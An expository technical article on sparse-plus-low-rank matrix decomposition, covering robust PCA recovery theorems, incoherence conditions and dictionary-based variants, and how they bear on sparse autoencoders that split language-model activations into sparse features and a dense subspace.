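# Sparse-plus-low-rank decomposition and sparse dictionaries with a dense subspace

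## What does it mean to split activations into a sparse part and a dense part?

Sparse-plus-low-rank decomposition means writing a matrix as the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse matrix, whose entries are mostly zero. In its best-known statistical use, the low-rank part holds the regular structure of a data set and the sparse part holds scattered large errors. Researchers who study language models face a related problem when they try to describe a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as combinations of a few meaningful directions at a time. The activations may also contain a dense component, which is present on nearly every input and can't be described this way. Here the sparse part is sparse only with respect to a dictionary, a long list of directions that researchers must learn from the same data.

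### Activations as a matrix

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. The activations of n tokens form the columns of a matrix X, which has m rows, one for each dimension of the activation. These matrices are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 500 million tokens and, for the open model Gemma-2-2B, activations of 2,304 dimensions.

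The rank of X is the number of linearly independent columns. If the rank is r, every activation lies in the same r-dimensional subspace, and X factors as UV', where the prime denotes the transpose. The r columns of U span the subspace, and each row of V holds one token's coordinates in it. The singular value decomposition expresses any matrix as a sum of rank-one terms, each the product of a column direction, a row direction and a non-negative weight called the singular value. The number of non-zero singular values equals the rank. Keeping only the k terms with the largest singular values, for k less than r, gives the rank-k matrix closest to X in squared error.

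A matrix is sparse when few of its entries are non-zero, so sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the axes usually makes most of a sparse matrix's entries non-zero, but it doesn't change the matrix's rank.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treated features as directions in activation space and showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which it called superposition. In one experiment, a network had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions, much as principal component analysis would, and dropped the other three. When the features were 90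 percent sparse, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

A space of m dimensions holds only m mutually perpendicular directions, but it holds exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Activations can therefore represent more features than they have dimensions. However, a readout along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping feature that is active on the same input, which is called interference.

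In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) write the activation as h = Wf, a sum of the columns of W weighted by the feature values f. This is the standard model of sparse coding, in which the columns are the atoms of a dictionary and the weights, mostly zero, are the code. They also explain why recovering the code calls for a better method than a linear map. A single linear map that works for every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of features active at once, whereas sparse optimisation can succeed with a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

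In a trained network nobody knows the dictionary in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer that learns the dictionary and a fast way of computing the code together. For an activation x it computes

s = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Ds + b

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a weight matrix and applies a function σ such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the code s and the dictionary D; b and c are constant vectors, the biases. Training minimises the average over tokens of

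‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖s‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second, the sum of the absolute code entries, pushes the code towards zero. Some variants drop the penalty and impose sparsity directly. TopK keeps the k largest code entries for each activation, and BatchTopK makes the same selection across a whole batch. Each hidden unit is a latent, and its column of D is the atom that the researcher hopes to interpret.

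Everything in x except the constant b has to pass through the sparse code. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues doubt that a sparse code suits the whole activation, and propose that the activation contains a low-rank dense component. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) traced latents that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens to a particular subspace. If they are right, some atoms that researchers treat as separate features of a language model are parts of one dense subspace, and neighbouring atoms may be distorted as well. Anyone who monitors or edits a model through its atoms would need to distinguish the atoms that are separate features from those that are parts of the dense subspace.

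### One model for both parts

A single equation covers the sparse part and the dense part:

X = UV' + DS + noise

U has m rows and r columns, with r much smaller than m, and its columns span the dense subspace. The entries of V are mostly non-zero, since nearly every token has a component in the dense subspace. D is the dictionary, with m rows and q columns, one per atom; q is often far larger than m. S is the sparse code, a matrix of q rows and n columns with only a few non-zero entries in each column. *COMPOT* (2026), a paper on compressing the weight matrices of language models, describes low rank geometrically as a "single shared subspace" and sparse dictionary learning as a "union-of-subspaces", because different columns can use different subsets of atoms. The product DS therefore need not be sparse or low rank, even though S is sparse.

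Three older methods drop out as special cases.

When D = 0, the model is X = UV' + noise, which is principal component analysis. The singular value decomposition solves it, and analysts usually subtract the mean activation first.

When D is the identity matrix, each atom is a single coordinate axis and the model becomes X = UV' + S + noise, which is robust principal component analysis. In *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, Candès, Li and colleagues (2009) studied the version without noise and proved that a convex program recovers the low-rank and sparse parts exactly, under conditions on both. They applied it to surveillance video, among other problems, with one frame per column. The stationary background is the low-rank part and the moving figures are the sparse part. Pixels are natural coordinates for the figures because each figure covers few of them. Elhage and colleagues see no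 reason why features should line up with the coordinate axes in the activations passed between a transformer's layers, so the identity matrix is not a suitable dictionary for those activations.

When U = 0, the model reduces to X = DS + noise, which is dictionary learning. *Robust Kronecker-Decomposable Component Analysis for Low-Rank Modeling* (Bahri, Panagakis and Zafeiriou, 2017) gives the standard form, which minimises the squared error of X − DS over both D and S while allowing each column of S at most a fixed number of non-zero entries. A sparse autoencoder addresses the same problem but must produce the code S with a single encoder layer.

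The sum can also be written as one product, with U and D side by side as a single dictionary and V' stacked on top of S as a single code. Sprechmann, Bronstein and Sapiro (2012) rewrite robust principal component analysis this way in *Learning Efficient Sparse and Low Rank Models*. The dense part is then a small block of atoms exempt from the sparsity penalty, and the two parts differ only in the constraints on their coefficients.

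The bias b of a sparse autoencoder is already a very limited dense part. It adds the same vector to every token, so it is equivalent to a rank-one UV' with constant coefficients. A dense subspace is a separate problem only when its coefficients vary from token to token.

### An example in three dimensions

Take activations with three dimensions and one always-on direction, u = (0, 0, 1). Let there be four atoms, of which one fires at a time with weight 1:

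d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0.6, −0.8, 0), d₄ = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

Four atoms in three dimensions are already in superposition. Suppose the first three tokens activate the first three atoms, and the dense coefficient takes the values 10, 12 and 9.

| Token | Dense part | Atom | Activation | Dense part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10u | d₁ | (1, 0, 10) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 12u | d₂ | (0, 1, 12) | (0, 1, 0) |
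| 3 | 9u | d₃ | (0.6, −0.8, 9) | (0.6, −0.8, 0) |

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine is 0.992 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.996 between 1 and 3, and 0.983 between 2 and 3, so the three activations point in nearly the same direction. Removing the dense part changes these cosines to 0, 0.6 and −0.8, which clearly shows that the tokens have different content.

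Subtracting the mean activation does not have the same effect. The mean is about (0.53, 0.07, 10.33), and subtracting it leaves −0.33, 1.67 and −1.33 in the third coordinate. Two of these are larger in magnitude than anything the atoms contribute.

### Identifiability

The example in the table was built from a known split, but a researcher has only the column of activations, and another split might explain them equally well. A decomposition is identifiable if it is the only one of the assumed form that fits the data, apart from harmless changes. For dictionaries, these are changes to the order of the atoms and their scale, since doubling an atom and halving its coefficients leaves their product the same. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, call a sparse coding unique in this sense if any other equally sparse coding matches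 it up to reordering and rescaling.

The simplest case fits the example. Suppose that the dense part has been removed exactly, that there is one token for each of the four atoms, and that no two atoms are parallel. Any other four-atom dictionary that also explains each token with a single atom must contain an atom parallel to each of the four remainders. Those four atoms make up the whole dictionary, so it is the original, reordered and rescaled. When several atoms are active per token, the proof is harder and requires many more tokens, but the conclusion still holds under suitable conditions.

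The factors of the dense part can change in more ways than those of the sparse part without changing their product. For any invertible r-by-r matrix Q, UV' = (UQ)(Q⁻¹V'), so data can determine at most the subspace that the columns of U span, not the individual columns.

Putting the two parts together creates an ambiguity that neither has alone, and the fourth atom of the example exhibits it. A token with dense coefficient 10 and atom d₄ has the activation (0.6, 0, 10.8). The same vector equals 10.8u + 0.6d₁. Both explanations are exact, and both use one dense coefficient and one active atom. In general, for any r-by-q matrix C,

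UV' + DS = U(V' − CS) + (D + UC)S

Every atom can therefore be shifted by any vector in the dense subspace if the dense coefficients change to compensate. Determining the atoms uniquely requires something more, such as an assumption that the dense coefficients vary independently of which atoms fire. Robust principal component analysis has a similar problem. Candès and colleagues give the example of a matrix with a 1 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, which is both sparse and rank one, so the data can't determine which part it belongs to.

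### Reconstruction, subspace and atoms

Three goals run together easily in discussions of these methods, and a method can reach one of them while missing another.

A reconstruction is good when x̂ is close to x. Researchers usually report explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the total variance around the mean. This measure is common because it requires no knowledge of the true parts. In the example, the best rank-one approximation to the three activations accounts for 99.3 percent of their squared length, even though it contains no atoms.

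An estimate has the right subspace if the estimated U spans the true dense subspace. The rank-one approximation nearly meets this criterion too, since its direction lies about 3 degrees from u. But the dense coefficients are around ten times the size of the sparse ones, so a small error in the direction greatly distorts the remainders. After the estimated direction is removed, the remainders of tokens 1 and 2 have a cosine of −0.77, although the true atoms are perpendicular. Even a perfect estimate of the subspace would not determine the atoms, because projecting out u exactly turns d₄ into (0.6, 0, 0), a shorter copy of d₁.

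Interpreters of language models want to find the right atoms, which can be checked directly only when the features are planted. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of synthetic activations, measures recovery with the mean correlation coefficient. This metric matches learned atoms one to one with planted features so that their total similarity is as large as possible, then averages the absolute cosines of the pairs. The benchmark's data follow the sparse model with a constant bias and no dense subspace, but even there, better reconstruction does not guarantee better recovery. One type of autoencoder, which selects its latents one after another, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves.

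Korznikov and colleagues found a wider gap. They planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active per sample on average, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more frequent than others, all four types of autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all from the most frequent. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while BatchTopK, at an explained variance of about 0.67, found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8.

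This is consistent with Hillar and Sommer, whose guarantee applies to codes that reproduce the data exactly at the assumed sparsity. The guarantee does not cover an autoencoder that leaves about 30 percent of the variance unexplained, and many wrong dictionaries can fit the data equally well at that level of error.

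## When can a low-rank matrix and a sparse matrix be recovered from their sum?

Robust principal component analysis models a matrix X as L + S, where L has a low rank r and most entries of S are zero. The theorems described here require S to be sparse in its entries, rather than in some other dictionary. L and S together have twice as many entries as X, so they cannot be recovered without further assumptions. In 2009 and 2010, several groups found conditions under which a convex program returns both matrices exactly.

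### Two ways for the split to fail

The first failure occurs when L is itself sparse, as in the earlier example of a matrix with a single non-zero entry.

The second occurs when S has low rank. Candès and colleagues describe a sparse part that occupies one column and cancels the corresponding column of L. Suppose L is the n-by-n matrix of ones, and S is −1 throughout the first column and 0 elsewhere. Their sum has zeros in its first column and ones everywhere else. This sum is itself a rank-one matrix, so no method could detect S from it. In a matrix with 1,000 columns, S fills 0.1 percent of the entries. Limiting the total number of non-zeros therefore can't rule out the problem, and the non-zeros must also be spread over the matrix.

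### Incoherence

To exclude the first failure, Candès and colleagues restrict the singular vectors of L. Write the singular value decomposition of the m-by-n matrix L as UΣV', where U and V each have r perpendicular columns of length one and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values. Let eᵢ be the vector along the i-th coordinate axis. L is incoherent with parameter μ if

max over i of ‖U'eᵢ‖² ≤ μr/m

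max over j of ‖V'eⱼ‖² ≤ μr/n

max over i, j of |(UV')ᵢⱼ| ≤ √(μr/(mn))

The quantity ‖U'eᵢ‖² is the squared length of the i-th row of U. The m squared lengths add up to r, so their average is r/m, and the first condition caps the largest at μ times the average. If all rows of U have the same length, this condition holds with μ = 1, the smallest possible value. If the column space contains a coordinate axis, the largest squared length is 1, and μ must be at least m/r. The dense direction u = (0, 0, 1) in the earlier three-dimensional example is therefore a worst case. The second condition sets the same kind of limit for the columns of X. For a matrix of activations, it fails when a few tokens account for most of the activation along one dense direction.

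The third condition limits the entries of the matrix UV', whose root-mean-square entry is √(r/(mn)). The first two conditions already limit these entries to μr/√(mn), so the third is stricter by a factor of √(μr).

### Principal component pursuit and its guarantee

The most direct method would look for the split that minimises the rank of L plus a multiple of the number of non-zeros in S. The decomposition problem is NP-hard in general, as Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, note, so an efficient method that works for every matrix is unlikely to exist. The alternative is to replace both counts with convex functions. The nuclear norm ‖L‖∗, which is the sum of the singular values, replaces the rank. The sum of absolute entries ‖S‖₁ replaces the number of non-zero entries. Principal component pursuit is the resulting program:

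minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = X

The main theorem of Candès and colleagues concerns this program. Let L be an n-by-n matrix that satisfies the three incoherence conditions. Let S have k non-zero entries, and let their positions be uniformly random among all sets of k positions. Then principal component pursuit with λ = 1/√n returns L and S exactly, with probability at least 1 − cn⁻¹⁰, provided that

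rank(L) ≤ ρᵣn/(μ log² n) and k ≤ ρₛn²

where c, ρᵣ and ρₛ are positive constants that don't depend on n. The sparse part may thus fill a fixed fraction of the matrix, however large the matrix is. The theorem leaves the values of the constants open, so it describes how the limits grow without giving a usable limit for a particular matrix. With n = 10,000, for example, n/log² n is about 118, and the theorem covers ranks up to 118ρᵣ/μ.

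Only the positions of the non-zero entries in S are random. L can be any incoherent matrix of suitable rank, with any singular values. The non-zero entries of S can have any signs and sizes, so they may be far larger than the entries of L. An earlier theorem, proved by Wright, Ganesh and colleagues (2009) in *Robust Principal Component Analysis: Exact Recovery of Corrupted Low-Rank Matrices via Convex Optimization*, also assumed that the singular vectors of L were uniformly random and that the non-zero entries of S had independent random signs. It allowed ranks up to a constant times n/log n. The later theorem drops both assumptions, but its limit on the rank is lower by a factor of order log n.

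A short argument removes the assumption that the errors have random signs. Suppose that recovery succeeds with high probability when each entry has an error with probability 2ρ and the errors have random signs. If we then fix a sign for each position and delete every error with the opposite sign, each position has an error with probability ρ, and all the remaining errors have the prescribed signs. Candès and colleagues prove that deleting errors never spoils a recovery that would otherwise succeed, so fixing the signs reduces the tolerated share of errors by at most a factor of two.

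Surprisingly, λ also needs no tuning, even though the right weight might seem to depend on the rank of L or the size of the errors, which are unknown. The proof yields a range of valid weights, and 1/√n is a simple value in that range. For practical work, Candès and colleagues recommend starting with 1/√n and suggest a larger λ when S is known to be very sparse, which allows recovery of an L with higher rank.

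For a rectangular matrix, let N be the larger dimension and M the smaller. The theorem holds with λ = 1/√N, rank(L) ≤ ρᵣM/(μ log² N) and k ≤ ρₛmn, with probability at least 1 − cN⁻¹⁰. The logarithm matters for activations because there are far more tokens than dimensions. With 2,304 dimensions and 500 million tokens, as in the Gemma-2-2B experiments mentioned earlier, λ is about 0.000045 and the rank limit is 5.7ρᵣ/μ. If ρᵣ is below 0.17, that limit is less than one, so the theorem covers no nonzero L. A square sample of 2,304 tokens would raise the limit to 38ρᵣ/μ. Extra tokens should not make the low-rank subspace harder to find, since an analyst could discard them, so the lower limit probably comes from the method of proof.

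### Why the program finds the right pair

The proof uses two linear spaces of matrices. The space Ω contains every matrix that is zero wherever S is zero. The space T contains every matrix of the form UA' + BV', where A and B are arbitrary matrices with r columns. The columns of UA' lie in the column space of L, and the rows of BV' lie in the row space of L. T is the tangent space at L of the set of matrices with rank at most r, so it contains the directions in which L can move without raising its rank, to first order.

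The two spaces are transversal if they meet only at zero. If we knew both spaces, we could find a member of T and a member of Ω that add up to X by solving a system of linear equations. This system has a unique solution exactly when the spaces are transversal. If a non-zero matrix H lay in both, L + H and S − H would also be a solution.

In both cases where uniqueness fails, transversality also fails. When the only non-zero entry of L is in the top left corner, T contains every matrix whose non-zero entries all lie in the first row or first column, so it contains any matrix of errors confined to those positions. When S fills the first column, Ω contains every matrix whose first column is in the column space of L and whose other columns are zero, and these matrices are also in T.

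The dimensions of T and Ω usually add up to much less than the dimension of the whole space. For n-by-n matrices, T has dimension r(2n − r), Ω has dimension k, and the whole space has dimension n². If the rank is 5 percent of n and 10 percent of the entries have errors, T and Ω together take up less than 20 percent of the dimensions. They can still share nonzero matrices, depending on how they are oriented. For an incoherent L and random errors with density ρ, Candès and colleagues show that, with high probability, the squared cosine of the smallest angle between T and Ω is at most slightly more than ρ. Their proof requires this cosine to be at most 1/2, which means an angle of at least 60 degrees.

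Transversality isn't enough by itself, because the program takes neither T nor Ω as input. It remains to show that every other split of X has a higher objective value. Any other split has the form (L + H, S − H), with H non-zero. A dual certificate is a single matrix Q that satisfies both

Q = UV' + W

Q = λ(sgn(S) + F)

Here W is perpendicular to T, and the largest singular value of W is below 1. The matrix sgn(S) holds the signs of the entries of S, with 0 where S is zero. F is zero wherever S is nonzero, and all entries of F are below 1 in absolute value.

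The first equation makes Q a subgradient of the nuclear norm at L. This means that Q gives the slope of a linear function that equals the nuclear norm at L and never exceeds it anywhere. The second makes Q a subgradient of λ‖·‖₁ at S. A move by H raises the first linear function by some amount and lowers the second by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. Because W and F stay strictly below their limits, a positive remainder is left over. Let β be the larger of the largest singular value of W and the largest absolute entry of F. The objective value rises by at least

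(1 − β)(‖H₁‖∗ + λ‖H₂‖₁)

where H₁ is the part of H perpendicular to T and H₂ is the part of H outside the positions in Ω. Both parts are zero only if H lies in T and Ω at once. Transversality rules that out, so (L, S) is the unique solution.

The certificate depends on the singular vectors of L and the positions and signs of the errors, but not on the singular values of L or the sizes of the errors. Arbitrarily large errors therefore don't prevent recovery.

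A rough calculation also explains the choice λ = 1/√n. At the positions without errors, the entries of Q must be smaller than λ, while those of UV' can be as large as √(μr)/n, so λ must be large enough. The part of Q perpendicular to T must have singular values below 1. A matrix of random signs with density ρ has a largest singular value of at most about 4√(ρn), and λ times this value must be below 1, so λ must also be small enough. With λ = 1/√n, the first requirement becomes roughly μr < n and the second roughly ρ < 1/16.

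Most of the proof shows that a certificate exists. Candès and colleagues build W from two pieces. One piece, found by least squares, supplies the values λ sgn(S) at the positions with errors. The other cancels UV' at those positions and is built with the golfing scheme, which David Gross introduced for a related problem. The scheme covers the error-free positions with about 2 log n random batches and uses each batch to correct what the previous ones left over. Each batch shrinks the remainder by a constant factor, so after the last one it is at most √r/n². This is small enough because a slightly inexact certificate is sufficient.

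### Guarantees for errors in arbitrary positions

Random positions are a strong assumption, and it's natural to ask what survives without it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave an answer that involves no probability at all. They define two numbers:

- ξ(L) is the largest entry, in absolute value, of any matrix in T whose largest singular value is at most 1. It is small when every matrix in T is spread out.
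- κ(S) is the largest singular value of any matrix in Ω whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value. It is small when no pattern on the support of S comes close to having low rank. (Chandrasekaran and colleagues write μ for this number, which would clash with the incoherence parameter.)

If ξ(L)κ(S) < 1, T and Ω are transversal. If ξ(L)κ(S) < 1/6, principal component pursuit recovers both matrices for an interval of weights λ. The first condition implies an uncertainty principle. Every non-zero matrix M belongs to both its own T and its own Ω, so those two spaces are not transversal and ξ(M)κ(M) ≥ 1. A non-zero matrix therefore cannot be very sparse and also have well-spread row and column spaces.

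To make the condition checkable, they bound the two numbers. Let d be the largest number of non-zeros in any row or column of S; then κ(S) ≤ d. Project each coordinate axis onto the row space and the column space of L, and let inc(L) be the greatest length among the projections; then ξ(L) ≤ 2 inc(L). Recovery therefore succeeds if

d · inc(L) < 1/12

For a square matrix, inc(L) is √(μr/n), where μ is the smallest value that satisfies the first two incoherence conditions. If n = 10,000, r = 1 and μ = 1, then inc(L) = 0.01 and d can be at most 8. Candès and colleagues restate the condition for columns only, but the original corollary also limits rows, so S may have at most 8 non-zeros in each row and each column, or 0.08 percent of the matrix. The weight must also lie in a narrow interval, from about 0.056 to 0.065 when d = 8, whereas 1/√n is 0.01. The interval depends on d and inc(L), which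 the analyst doesn't know in practice. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest solving the program for many weights and looking for a range where the solution doesn't change.

*Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2010) gives a better deterministic guarantee. Suppose the entries of U are at most √(c₂/m) in absolute value and those of V at most √(c₂/n), and S has at most c₁m/r non-zeros in each column and c₁n/r in each row. Then recovery is exact for a suitable λ if c₁c₂ ≤ 1/15. The table applies both conditions to a matrix with n = 10,000 and perfectly flat singular vectors, for which μ = 1 and c₂ = 1.

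| Rank of L | Non-zeros allowed per row and column, Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Non-zeros allowed per row and column, Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 666 |
| 10 | 2 | 66 |
| 100 | 0 | 6 |

At rank one, the newer condition allows errors in nearly 7 percent of the matrix's entries, in any arrangement within the limits. The weight then has to be about 0.0005, one twentieth of 1/√n.

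Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their result is weaker than the theorem for random positions by roughly a factor of the rank. A small example shows that this loss is unavoidable for errors in arbitrary positions. Suppose the rows are divided into r equal blocks, and the column space of L consists of all vectors that are constant on each block. If the row space is flat, L satisfies all three incoherence conditions with μ = 1. If S cancels one block of one column of L, it has only m/r non-zeros, but X still has rank at most r, so the split isn't unique.

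The same construction shows why random positions help so much. With n = 10,000 and rank 1,000, each block has 10 entries, and there are 10 million block-column pairs. If a random 10 percent of the entries are in error, the probability that a given pair is entirely in error is one in 10 billion, so the fatal pattern will almost certainly not occur. At rank 2,500, each block has only 4 entries, and about 2,500 of the 25 million pairs are entirely in error, so the fatal pattern occurs even when the errors are random.

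Chandrasekaran and colleagues state that their analysis carries over to rectangular matrices if the larger dimension replaces n. Hsu and colleagues reply that this does not seem possible, because the left and right singular vectors have different numbers of entries and therefore entries of different typical size, and that the smaller dimension should govern the result. The two groups' conditions give very different limits for activations. With 2,304 dimensions, 500 million tokens and a flat L of rank one, inc(L) is 1/48, so the condition of Chandrasekaran and colleagues allows 3 non-zeros in each row and column, or at most 6,912 among more than a trillion entries. The condition of Hsu and colleagues treats rows and columns separately, and allows 153 non-zeros per column and 33 million per row.

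### Small noise in every entry

Real data are rarely an exact sum of a low-rank and a sparse matrix. In *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2010), the model is X = L + S + Z, where the noise Z may affect every entry. The only assumption about Z is that its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most a known number δ. The program becomes

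minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁ subject to ‖X − L − S‖_F ≤ δ

Under the same conditions as the noise-free theorem, and with the same λ, the estimates L̂ and Ŝ satisfy with high probability

‖L̂ − L‖²_F + ‖Ŝ − S‖²_F ≤ Cn²δ²

for a constant C. For an m-by-n matrix, mn replaces n². The proof reuses the dual certificate: if one exists for the noise-free problem, the noisy program is automatically stable. It also gives an explicit bound of (8√5n + √2)δ for the square root of the left-hand side.

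The bound is proportional to the noise level, so the error goes to zero as the noise does, but the factor n makes the bound very loose. For n = 200 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each entry, δ is about 20, and the explicit bound allows a root-mean-square error of about 358 per entry. Zhou and colleagues ran simulations at this size, with rank 10 and errors between −5 and 5 in 20 percent of the entries. They compared the program with an oracle, a least-squares fit that is given T and Ω. The program's error was only about twice the oracle's, and it grew roughly linearly with the noise. When they increased n at a fixed rank and a fixed share of errors, the error per entry fell. They conclude that their analysis loses a factor of n in one step, which converts between norms using inequalities that hold for any matrix.

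Hsu and colleagues also bound the error when there is noise, without assuming random positions. When c₁c₂ ≤ 1/15 and λ is in the right range, the absolute errors in either estimate sum to at most 5.5 times the limit on the sum of the noise's absolute values, plus 4.5/λ times the limit on its nuclear norm. The analyst has to supply both limits because the program uses them as constraints.

### Solving the program

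General-purpose interior-point solvers can handle principal component pursuit only for matrices with fewer than about 100 rows and columns, since the cost of one step grows with the sixth power of n. Candès and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian method instead. It adds to the objective a matrix Y of multipliers, which enforces the constraint L + S = X, and a quadratic penalty with weight τ on violations of it. Each iteration has three steps:

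1. Set L to X − S + Y/τ, with its singular values shrunk by 1/τ.
2. Set S to X − L + Y/τ, with its entries shrunk by λ/τ.
3. Add τ(X − L − S) to Y.

Shrinking by t moves a number towards zero by t, and replaces it with zero if its absolute value is less than t. Shrinking by 2, for instance, turns 5 into 3 and 1 into 0. The first step removes small singular values and so keeps the rank low, while the second removes small entries and keeps S sparse. (Candès and colleagues print the thresholds as τ and λτ, and the first Y with a minus sign, but the updates given here follow from the function that they minimise.)

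The first step takes most of the time because it needs a singular value decomposition. But only the singular values above the threshold matter, and in practice there are often no more of these than the rank of L. Candès and colleagues set τ to mn/(4‖X‖₁) and stop when the Frobenius norm of X − L − S is at most 10⁻⁷ times that of X.

### Simulations

Candès and colleagues tested the program on random n × n matrices of rank 0.05n. They formed L as the product of two Gaussian matrices and placed errors of +1 or −1 at random positions. The table gives the relative error, ‖L̂ − L‖_F / ‖L‖_F, and the running time on a desktop workstation of the period.

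| n | Rank | Relative error, 5% of entries in error | Time (s) | Relative error, 10% of entries in error | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.4 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 13.7 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 61.8 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 64.5 |
| 3,000 | 150 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 185.2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 191.0 |

The program found the correct rank and number of errors every time, and it needed only 15 to 17 singular value decompositions at every size. For n = 3,000 with 5 percent errors, the original table lists a rank of 250, which looks like a misprint, since 5 percent of 3,000 is 150.

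In a second set of experiments, Candès and colleagues tested when recovery fails. They fixed n at 400, varied the rank and the share of errors, and ran 10 trials for each combination, counting a trial as a success if the relative error was at most 10⁻³. Recovery succeeded across a large region where both the rank and the share of errors were low. In parts of this region, the errors were much larger than the low-rank component. When the rank divided by n equals the share of errors, the Frobenius norm of S is 20 times that of L.

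Candès and colleagues then repeated the experiment with errors that had the same signs as the entries of L. The region of success appeared somewhat larger than before, although such errors might be expected to be harder to separate from L. One corner of the region had an odd shape, which several different solvers reproduced and which they could not explain. In a third version, they gave the program the locations of the unusable entries, so it only had to fill them in. It succeeded over a much wider range of ranks and densities, so much of the difficulty comes from not knowing where the errors are.

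In the surveillance videos, the positions of the errors aren't random, because a pedestrian covers a connected patch of pixels and occupies neighbouring patches in successive frames. Candès and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore doesn't guarantee success. The program still separated the moving pedestrians from the background in 200 frames from an airport, which formed a 25,344 by 200 matrix. It took 806 iterations and about 43 minutes. One person who stood still throughout the clip ended up in the low-rank part.

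## What changes when the second part is sparse in a known dictionary?

The theorems of the previous section require the sparse part to have few non-zero entries. *Compressed sensing of low-rank plus sparse matrices* (2020) describes these entries as arbitrary deviations from a global model. That would suit a few outlier activation coordinates that occasionally take extreme values, but not features in superposition, whose directions usually have a non-zero entry in every coordinate. A single active feature then fills a whole column of X, so the product DS has almost no zeros, however sparse the code S is. If 20 active atoms each had non-zero entries in only 5 of 2,304 coordinates, they would fill at most about 4 percent of a column, a density that principal component pursuit handled easily in simulations.

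If D is square with orthonormal atoms, the problem reduces to the standard one in rotated coordinates, because multiplying by the transpose gives D'X = D'L + S. The incoherence conditions then limit how closely the dense subspace aligns with any atom, rather than with any coordinate axis. But such a dictionary has only m atoms, and superposition requires more than m.

### The model and the convex program

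The general model is X = L + DS, where the analyst knows the m-by-q dictionary D and wants both L and S. As before, m is the number of dimensions, n the number of tokens and r the rank of L. The convex program changes only in its constraint:

minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + DS = X

Mardani, Mateos and Giannakis (2012), in *Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices*, studied this program for finding anomalies in network traffic. A network operator can easily measure the total traffic on each link, but not the separate flows between pairs of nodes. Each atom of D lists the links on one flow's route, so the operator knows D from the routing table. Ordinary traffic follows regular daily patterns and forms L, while a sudden surge in one flow is a non-zero entry of S. On three weeks of data from Internet2, an American backbone network with 41 links and 121 flows, the program detected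 93 percent of the anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 4 percent. The reference anomalies were themselves estimates, which Mardani and colleagues obtained by applying principal component pursuit to separate records of the flows.

*A Dictionary-Based Generalization of Robust PCA with Applications to Target Localization* (Rambhatla, Li and colleagues, 2019) extends the theory to a wider class of dictionaries. It applies the theory to finding a material in an image whose pixels record light at many wavelengths, given examples of the material's spectrum.

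In both applications, D is given rather than learned from the data. Rambhatla and Haupt (2012), in *Semi-blind Source Separation via Sparse Representations and Online Dictionary Learning*, point out that assuming a known D may be restrictive in practice. A sparse autoencoder has to learn its dictionary, which is a harder problem than the one the results below address.

### How the atoms can imitate the dense part

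Knowing D removes one ambiguity described earlier, since nobody can now shift the atoms along the dense subspace. But it exposes another. If the atoms span all m dimensions, as those of an overcomplete dictionary normally do, every column of L is a combination of atoms. Then L = DB for some matrix B, and

X = D(B + S)

explains the data with no dense part at all. Only the fact that B isn't sparse keeps the two parts separate.

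In the three-dimensional example from the first section, u = (0, 0, 1) equals 1.25d₄ − 0.75d₁, so two atoms can replace the dense direction with a code whose l1 norm is 2 per unit. Suppose that S = 0 and the dense coefficient has the same size a on all n tokens. Keeping the dense part in L adds a√n to the objective, while moving it into the code adds 2λan. The program therefore keeps it in L only if λ is above 1/(2√n). In general, if no atom has a cosine above t with u, any code for u has an l1 norm of at least 1/t.

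The earlier swap of d₄ for 0.6d₁, with 0.8u added to the dense part, causes a more serious problem, because it remains possible when D is known. Suppose the dense coefficient is +10 or −10 equally often, whichever atom is active, and each of the four atoms is active on a quarter of the tokens. The true split has an objective value of 10√n + λn and the false one has 10.008√n + 0.9λn, so the false split has the lower value whenever λ is above 0.08/√n. When λ is below about 0.51/√n, moving the whole dense part into the code also gives a lower value than the true split. These two ranges cover every λ, so no choice of λ recovers the true split.

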